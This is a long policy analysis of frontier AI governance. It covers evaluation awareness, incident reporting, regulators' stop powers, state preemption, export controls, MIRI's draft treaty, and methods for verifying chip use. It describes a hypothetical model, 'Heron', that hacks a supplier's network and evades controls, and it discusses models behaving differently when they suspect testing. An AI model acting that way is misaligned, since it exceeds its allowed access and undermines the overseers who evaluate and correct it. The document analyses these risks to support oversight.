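Even a well-staffed evaluator may not learn how Heron behaves when nobody is testing it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may behave just as well in ordinary use, but a good result under these conditions is weak evidence that it does.

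Evaluators could count only the runs in which a model expresses no suspicion that it is being tested. Suppose a standard allows harmful behavior in at most 1% of such runs. If an evaluator sees no harmful behavior in n runs, the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n, so 300 clean runs would be enough. But if only 4% of runs qualify, the evaluator needs about 7,500 runs in total to get 300. Those 300 might also be unusually simple cases, or the model might have been suspicious without writing it down.

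More realistic tests would help for a while. Evaluators can reuse real tasks from inside the company or hide a test in a long stretch of normal work. Developers could train a model not to mention tests, but that would make the 96% figure look better without making the results more trustworthy.

A national standard should therefore not allow wide use of Heron based on behavioral tests alone. It should also require monitoring the model's real work and setting limits that hold even if the model is misaligned, such as human approval before it changes its own monitoring system. Lehane calls for requiring companies to monitor for misaligned behavior and demonstrate effective safeguards. This is better than requiring a one-time test, though monitoring depends on the model's written reasoning staying honest and readable.

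### Reporting incidents and near misses

Suppose that in its second month of internal use, Heron breaks into a supplier's network to get data for an experiment. Nobody is hurt, and the company shuts Heron down within an hour.

The developer might never have to report this break-in to California. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But under its definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which may or may not describe this break-in. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter, but that does not help if the incident falls outside the definition. The EU requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and its voluntary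 code of practice allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

Victims also need to know when a model has broken through their security. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to promptly notify anyone whose security their models circumvent during development or evaluation. Under Lehane's wording, the duty would apply when a model materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. Heron's supplier would then learn of the break-in, but the duty would not cover an attempt that the supplier's security had stopped.

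Developers should also report near misses, which are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. American pilots have been able to report unsafe events confidentially to NASA since 1976, with some protection from penalties. AI developers could have a similar system for cases in which a model tried to escape but containment held. Fines for failing to report are still necessary, but fining companies for every near miss they honestly report would discourage them from looking for near misses.

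Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects certain whistleblowers, but the advocacy group ARI complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave employees no way to report violations.

The maximum penalties differ widely. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the July FRONTIER Act up to $1 million per violation per day. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. A single violation under the FRONTIER Act would have to last 1,500 days, or about four years, to cost as much. A company that expects to win a race to superintelligence might regard SB 53's maximum as a minor expense.

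### Corrections and emergency stops

After the break-in, a regulator should be able to choose a response that fits the danger. It might order the company to repair its monitoring and retest Heron, remove the model's internet access, or limit its use to a small team. If Heron kept evading controls, the regulator might have to suspend all use of the model and stop its training.

The Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Under their frontier laws, California and New York can fine a company but cannot order it to stop a training run. SAFE's emergency halting orders would fill that gap, and a separate bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm".

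Without such a law, the federal government has improvised. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, blocking their release, and then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Khan also complained that the government had not hired the experts it needed.

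The June executive order called for a voluntary review of new models and expressly did not create mandatory licensing. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted in July that the administration had not published the procedures, standards or definitions. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but kept it private. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review is voluntary in name only. A secret standard can stop a dangerous model, but Heron's developer can't design Heron to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it equally to every company.

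A statute could keep stop orders fast and make them much less arbitrary. It would specify who can issue an order, what evidence they need, and how soon the order expires unless a court extends it. The Senate negotiators would let a company challenge a blocking decision in federal court. For an emergency order, Heron should stay off while the court decides, since a dangerous model could do damage during the appeal. The company could ask for a hearing within days and for compensation if officials had acted without good reason.

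American law could make broader controls harder to impose. Courts are suspicious of rules that stop people from publishing research, and an agency writing a licensing rule must follow slow procedures that can lead to lawsuits. Congress can reduce these problems by regulating how dangerous systems are operated rather than what people publish, and by giving the agency explicit authority.

The wording also matters because companies will try to influence it. In October 2026, AI safety advocates complained that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic agreed to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A high standard of proof would protect companies from careless officials, but evaluators might not be able to meet it when the model recognizes most of their tests.

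### Should federal law override state laws?

Congress has been moving away from broad preemption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a 10-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act proposed a three-year preemption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper thought this preemption could override three state laws on frontier developers (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

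The July FRONTIER Act kept its preemption of state laws, and the Senate draft described in September would also override them. But the revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE would all leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Sara Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, also wants Utah and other states to be free to set their own safeguards.

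Supporters of preemption have a reasonable point about frontier models. Heron's dangers are the same in every state, few state agencies can test it, and two regulators might give conflicting orders. For example, California might want the company to publish a test result that federal officials consider too dangerous to reveal.

However, preempting state laws is only as safe as the federal law that replaces them. Most of SAFE would not apply until 18 months after it passed. If such a law passed in January 2027 and immediately overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act, most of its duties would not begin until the middle of 2028, and Heron might be trained, used and replaced in the meantime. State laws also provide a backup if a president tells the federal regulator to ignore a problem.

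Congress could avoid most of the conflict by overriding a state requirement only where an equally strong federal one is already in force. States could keep stricter rules as long as companies could obey both the state and federal ones. That would give developers less certainty than a single national rulebook, but they would have to follow state rules until such a rulebook took effect anyway.

### What national law can reach abroad

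A government can set conditions for selling to its own people. The EU's duties apply to foreign developers that offer their models there, and China can block foreign AI services that break its rules. If Heron's developer wants European customers, it may find it easier to adopt the European requirements everywhere than to build a separate model for Europe. It could also give up those customers, particularly if Heron is more valuable for doing research than as a product.

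Washington also has power over foreign users of American models. In June it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". Such measures can stop a dangerous model from spreading, but can also cut off allies who might help test it. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner asks whether the unpublished federal framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's institute could not examine Heron before release.

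Export controls on chips are the main way the United States tries to affect AI development in China. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, including many made in foreign factories with American technology. These controls can slow Chinese developers down, which gives American developers more time to work on safety, but they don't make Chinese developers more careful.

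Export controls on chips work only if governments maintain and enforce them. In December 2025, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to demand information about what she described as the administration's failure to enforce the controls (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). After the December hearings on Megaspeed, lawmakers planned to question the commerce secretary on December 17.

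Export controls can also make a rival more hostile, so a larger lead does not automatically leave more room for safety. In the two-team race model, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. In an invented example, a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6. If controls increased the lead to 0.4 but raised enmity to 0.8, the safety level would fall to 0.5. Nobody knows how much hostility the real controls have caused.

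National law has much less effect on a developer that doesn't need foreign customers or newly imported chips. A foreign government could train a model on chips it already owns or makes, keep the model secret, and use it only for its own research. An American regulator with the power to inspect every copy of Heron would still have no right to enter that government's data center.

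## What would a global mechanism need in order to work?

A global mechanism could bind both the United States and China only if each could check what happens in the other's data centers. It would also need a limit that inspectors can measure and a penalty severe enough to deter cheating.

The most detailed design is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It would impose a worldwide halt, but governments with a less drastic aim would face many of the same practical problems.

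### MIRI's draft treaty

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council. They would be its only members at first, and each would have a veto. A technical body under a director-general would track chips, check how their owners use them, and decide which research is too dangerous. Other countries could join the agreement without a seat on the council. Countries in the agreement could own and make AI chips under supervision, while those that stayed out could not buy them.

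Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not a party to most treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements, under which Taiwan accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. It could use only methods on an approved list, and it would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, since many of these are freely available.

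These limits are very low. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the threshold in California's frontier law is 100 times higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed treaties with bans that start between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, of which MIRI's is the strictest. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The treaty would therefore block many harmless models, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

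People could keep using existing models. This was a fairly safe concession in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that those models could do little to help build superintelligence. It is less safe now that frontier developers are working to automate their own research, because inspectors would also have to watch what existing models do.

The treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Each country would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. That deadline looks unrealistic even by MIRI's own timetable, which starts with clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and reaches 16-chip clusters only in the second year.

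The treaty would also ban some research, including work on training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would restrict research on better AI chip designs and on methods for training a model across many scattered sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize, or bomb the facilities involved. Each country would also have to punish its own researchers for banned work.

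The halt would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment research has had several years of success, experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can control misuse. They also want a globally monitored project to do the development. Both founding countries have a veto, so either could keep the halt in force indefinitely. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, a condition that seems very hard to enforce against a nuclear power.

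### What 16 chips can do

An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Sixteen chips then do

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

The cluster does about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year, so it needs about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% utilization. Either way, an unmonitored cluster is too slow for most people who might want to break the limit.

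Better algorithms undermine this calculation. They cut the compute requirement by two-thirds each year, so a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 10²⁴/3ᵗ after t years.

| Years of algorithmic progress | FLOP for the same performance | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 2 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 3 weeks |
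| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1 week |

After a little over four years, the compute required has fallen a hundredfold. A developer could then train the same model with less than 10²² FLOP without having to tell anyone. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take only 10²⁴, which 16 unmonitored chips could supply in five years.

The director-general could lower the limits immediately for up to 30 days, after which both governments would have to agree. But with lower limits, inspectors would have to find smaller clusters, and at some point they would be looking for ordinary computers. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips.

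A research ban might slow the erosion considerably. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that it would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress also slowed to a tenth of its old rate, the hundredfold drop would take about 42 years instead of four. Progress might slow less than that, because about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used fewer than eight H100s, which the treaty would leave unmonitored. But some of the most important ideas show their full value only in large training runs, so they would still be hard to test in secret.

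### Finding the chips

A global mechanism would naturally start with production and sales records, because few companies can make frontier AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates nearly all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A country could not easily build a secret factory for such chips. Governments could also stop production as a last resort.

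Records are less complete for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Smuggling is part of the problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even a perfect sales record would not show what buyers do with their chips.

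Governments could begin testing verification methods without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks that an exporting country could soon introduce, such as live video tours in which an auditor directs the camera to confirm that restricted chips are where they should be. A country that used these checks for its own export controls would learn which ones work before it had to rely on them in a treaty.

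Satellites can find the largest data centers. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which is unusual for a building of its size. Smaller data centers look more like hospitals or offices. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, image-recognition software found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Satellite images also can't show whether a data center is training a model or serving customers.

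Inspectors who enter a building can at least determine whether it contains AI chips. Arms control treaties have used inspectors for decades, so this method could be used as soon as governments allow it. MIRI's treaty would require access to a suspected site within 24 hours, with at most 20 of these challenge inspections per country each year. The world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and many more below that size. Twenty inspections a year would be enough to follow up good leads but not to search a large country.

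MIRI's inspection rule also has a serious flaw, because every challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no member has ever requested one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Under that rule, a country that vetoed an inspection of its own site would at least be violating the treaty.

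### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether the owner is training a banned model. The owner can declare what each cluster is running, and monitoring devices outside the chips can check the declaration. Some record the data passing between chips, while others measure power use. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a system that would work roughly like this:

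1. The data center produces a digital fingerprint of the code and data it uses. The fingerprint doesn't reveal them, but the owner can't later substitute something else without the change showing.
2. The owner sends the originals, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprints and test whether the work followed the rules.
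4. Only the result leaves the building.

This would show whether declared chips did what their owner claimed, but it would miss undeclared chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install the external devices in as little as several months of focused work. They still judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computations today, though five years of serious effort could make it possible.

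Baker and colleagues are more cautious, expecting that countries could get around such devices until researchers make substantial progress on several open problems. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperating data centers, but that nobody has systematically tested it against owners who try to hide their training. Rivals negotiating a treaty have to assume that some owners will try to hide it.

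Engineers have at least begun to build and test the parts. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses laboratory measurements of the current that an Nvidia H200 draws. This is still far from monitoring a data center with thousands of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data center and the outside world. Doing so would provide raw evidence of how the owner used the compute, but others would still have to determine whether that use was legal.

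Chips could also monitor themselves. A chip might count its own operations, stop at a limit, or need a regularly renewed license to keep running. Self-monitoring could give the most precise record of any method, but it is the least ready. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the world's chips have the feature. H100s already count their operations, but their designers intended the counters to find faults, not to police an unwilling owner.

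Governments might not trust these chips either. As Harack and colleagues point out, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China could suspect that an American design hides a way to spy or to switch the chip off, and the United States could suspect the same of a Chinese one.

A treaty that took effect in 2027 would therefore have to rely on inspectors and external devices for its first several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that these methods take a long time to test and install, and urges governments to start early. As a crude fallback until the methods are good enough, MIRI's treaty requires owners to switch off any cluster if inspectors can't tell what it is doing. Inspectors can already confirm that a machine is off, but shutdowns would be very costly for businesses that depend on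 AI.

### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies can look for secret projects without the other country's permission. They can intercept messages, recruit informants and watch for unusual chip purchases. They already do this kind of work, so they need no new technology. But an agency often can't publish its evidence without exposing its sources, and other countries may not believe an accusation they can't check. MIRI's proposed treaty would have members promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in the 1970s.

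Employees may know things that satellites can't detect. Scher lists 28 ways to help verify a research ban, many of which involve people. Inspectors could interview researchers or work full-time inside AI companies, much as US nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, although exposing a financial fraud is much less dangerous than exposing a state secret.

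Governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programs quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to keep track of many of them. But a small, loyal team may say nothing, and lie detectors are not reliable enough to expose the secret. Automation will make this worse, because a project in which AI systems did most of the research would have few human employees who could report it.

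No single detection method would be enough, but several together could make cheating risky. Suppose satellites, informants and chip records each have a 40% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, and over two years it is 95%. The real chance would be lower, because a government that can silence its employees is probably also good at hiding buildings from satellites.

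### How long monitoring would be enough

Detection is useful only if it leaves time to respond. Gan modeled a pause in which a leading country and its follower both keep doubling their compute every six months, though neither is supposed to use it for more capable models. If the follower started cheating in month 24, it would catch up in less than six months, compared with 12 months if it cheated from the start of the pause.

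The less time a country has to respond, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter its rival. In Gan's example, about 19 months into the pause, the follower could catch up in about 6.9 months, and monitoring starts to cost more than the agreement is worth to at least one side. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth signing.

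Those dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan assumed, so they do not predict how long a real agreement would last. But cheating does get easier every month under a treaty that freezes models and lets the stock of chips grow. MIRI's treaty partly addresses this by letting its Executive Council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. Gan also finds that the agreement lasts longer, about 25 months, if both countries commit to extra safety research and each can verify that the other is doing it.

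### Lighter designs

Common tests and incident reporting would be much easier to arrange than a halt. The United States and China could start without other countries by agreeing on a set of tests for dangerous capabilities and on which accidents to report. Each could repeat the other's tests on any model the other had released. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board with the broader aim of independently confirming how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly.

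Harack and colleagues think that countries can already verify an agreement to share knowledge about AI risks, within political limits. But a government could share only its less embarrassing incidents, and its partner might never know. If the partner found out, it could stop sharing in return. This penalty is mild, but the agreement also requires little. It would give both countries warnings they might otherwise miss, while leaving them free to race.

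An agency modeled on the IAEA would add inspections. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines what each of the agency's methods offers for AI. Ansari concludes from the nuclear case that equipment does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering.

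But the nuclear bargain would need changes. Most countries accept IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, but the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have to accept the same inspections. An AI agency that exempted the United States and China would miss most frontier development. The IAEA also depends on the UN Security Council to punish serious violations, and both countries have a veto there. Losing access to foreign chips would be a real penalty for most members, but much less of one for the United States, or for China if it can make enough of its own.

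In a joint development project, countries would pool their chips, money and researchers. Harack and colleagues rate this kind of agreement as verifiable today, because members can see what happens inside an institution they run together. They compare it with the European Coal and Steel Community, through which former enemies shared control of industries needed for war.

Members of a joint AI project could not see what the other members were doing outside it. If they kept their national projects, the joint one would be another competitor in the race. To end the race, it would have to be the only project allowed to build more capable models, and inspectors would have to search for other projects much as they would under a halt. Researchers might also take what they learned back to a project at home. Shared control could make war less likely, but it would not by itself solve the alignment problem.

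| Design | Who must join | Evidence needed | Penalty for cheating | Benefit of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common tests and incident reports | The United States and China | Repeatable tests and incident records | Partners stop sharing | Earlier warnings |
| Inspection agency | The United States, China and the main chip-making countries | Chip inventories and data center inspections | Loss of access to chips | Supervised access to chips |
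| Joint project | Every country with a frontier developer | Open project records and checks for outside projects | Expulsion and loss of what the country contributed | Shared control and results |
| MIRI's halt | The United States and China, then nearly every other country | Chip inventories, workload monitoring and checks on research | Sanctions, then force | Supervised chips and an end to the race |

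MIRI expects governments to reach a halt in stages. They would begin by making a joint declaration and exchanging limited information, then tell each other about large training runs in advance, and only later accept binding limits. Each step would test whether the other side keeps its word. The plan makes political sense, but it takes time, during which algorithms improve and countries buy more chips.

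### Secret projects

A government could sign a treaty and then build superintelligence in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail as developers need less compute. They could not rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide.

At the rate used above, 10,000 H100s would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. A secret project of that size could break the treaty but might still be far from superintelligence. It would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and about eight years to reach 10²⁷. It would have to keep its staff quiet and its power supply hidden the whole time. Its chips would also age, and they would be hard to replace if inspectors were tracking every new one.

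Secret projects are therefore a weaker objection to a treaty in its first years than later. With two more years of algorithmic progress, the same site could do in about a month what had taken nine months. The treaty's success would then depend on how well the research ban works, which is among the hardest parts to verify. Governments would have to weigh this danger against that of rivals racing openly with far more chips. A secret project would be slower than an open one, but a country that had stopped its own development could still lose to it.

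### Military and commercial secrets

An inspector who can see everything in a data center can also steal its secrets. The most valuable secret is often the model itself, and military data centers contain others. Governments have good reason to fear that a rival would use inspections to spy. Gan cites research arguing that arms control is rare for this reason. The pause model includes the resources that monitoring uses but not this loss of security.

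To limit what inspectors can take away, Scher and colleagues would bar them from removing data or storage devices from a training site. The country under inspection would have to approve the members of any challenge team, and sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. Its inspectors stayed outside the gates of former missile factories and checked large vehicles as they left.

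Watching from outside works less well for AI, because a model can leave a building as data rather than by truck. The neutral data center would do more to solve the problem, because inspectors would learn whether the other country had obeyed the rules without seeing its models. But nobody has yet built one that rival powers trust, and it would be a major target for spies, since both countries' secrets would pass through it. Harack and colleagues also expect verification of rules for AI in weapons to remain limited, even after five years of work.

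A treaty could avoid some of these difficulties by exempting small military systems and monitoring only large clusters. Each country can also help now, on its own, by keeping AI data centers away from secret military sites so that later inspections would expose less.

### Enforcement and the risk of war

MIRI's treaty would allow members to attack a data center if they had credible evidence that somebody there was trying to build superintelligence. Members would promise not to retaliate against a limited strike. An attacking member would normally have to try sanctions and diplomacy first, announce what it was attacking and why, and stop once the danger had passed.

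The promise not to retaliate is the least convincing part. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A Chinese missile strike on a data center in Texas might start a nuclear war whatever the two governments had signed, and faulty intelligence could lead to such an attack even if nobody had cheated. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. A leader certain of that might accept the risk of a strike, but few leaders will be certain.

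Force is a more credible threat against a smaller country that refuses to join, and sanctions or a ban on chip sales might be enough to stop one. Between the United States and China, the more believable penalty for cheating is that the other side resumes development. In Gan's model, this threat deters cheating as long as the honest country detects the cheating early enough. Carrying out the threat doesn't require a military attack, but it restarts the race that the treaty was supposed to end.

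Scher and colleagues also mention penalties built into the hardware. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently disable its large clusters, or both could place important data centers in third countries that could seize them if either side withdrew. New chips might need regular approval from several governments to keep working. These methods would punish cheating faster than sanctions and less dangerously than an air strike. But they would also let a rival shut down much of a country's economy, so neither government is likely to accept them until it fears superintelligence more than it fears the other.

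## How much have governments agreed so far?

By early December 2026, governments had agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for incidents and to work on common tests. No agreement between the United States and China limited what a developer may build, and none let either country inspect the other's data centers. The steps governments have taken can be compared by who took part, what they promised, whether the promise binds them, and whether anyone can check that they keep it.

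### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, called the result of the first meeting "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments said they wanted strategic stability, but Washington presented a set of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine.

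Before the September meeting, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to benefit China, while Chinese leaders and Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to benefit America, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Even so, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, although officials had met on the subject in Geneva in 2024.

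The White House then published its account of what the two presidents had agreed as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese government's as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The AI passages are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, with the next exchange "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI", and its list of eight outcomes includes no such agreement.

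A more serious difference is that Washington accepts the dialogue as a substitute for global rules, while Beijing accepts it as a supplement to them. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Kratsios applied his objection to global governance to this dialogue too. On September 28, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, and the ministry's spokesman replied that China wants the UN to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

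Neither text defines "incident". Suppose Heron, the hypothetical American model, broke into a hospital's network in Shanghai. Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing, but neither text requires a warning, sets a deadline for one or lists what it must contain. Under Bessent's original proposal, American officials might also decide that the break-in did not affect national security.

The Chinese list adds that the two countries' militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This item does not mention AI, but the memorandum could help if one side mistook an AI system's cyberattack for a deliberate one.

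### Shenzhen and the chip controls

The presidents met again on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. Neither government published any guardrails. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not use the word "guardrails" or mention a session of the AI dialogue. It reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

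It is hard to tell what Trump means by a guardrail. In September he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Justice Department. If he meant the same thing in Shenzhen, the agreement might amount to each country enforcing its own laws. On the day of the meeting, he also spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

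A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached a more specific agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government included this in a written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

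In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower promise that people would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but "involved" is vague. It could describe an officer who spends an hour checking one target or one who approves 200 targets in a minute, and an inspector could not tell which by looking at the weapon.

Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Two months earlier, Xi had made loosening them one of his main requests. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the presidents holding hands and briefly hugging while the dispute over chips remained unsettled. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new restrictions as a threat to the improvement in relations.

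The meeting went ahead anyway, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. The two governments can evidently compete over chips and discuss safety in the same week. But the restrictions may make a verified agreement harder to reach. Inspectors would need China to declare its chips, and a government that expects further restrictions has a reason to hide how many it has and how it got them. Supporters of the restrictions could answer, as McGuire does, that Beijing will negotiate seriously only once it believes it cannot catch up, though nothing published after Shenzhen suggests that Beijing believes this yet.

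### The Call for Control

Other governments have gone further, at least in writing. On September 21, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement, published on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and other leaders can still sign. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing.

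The signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

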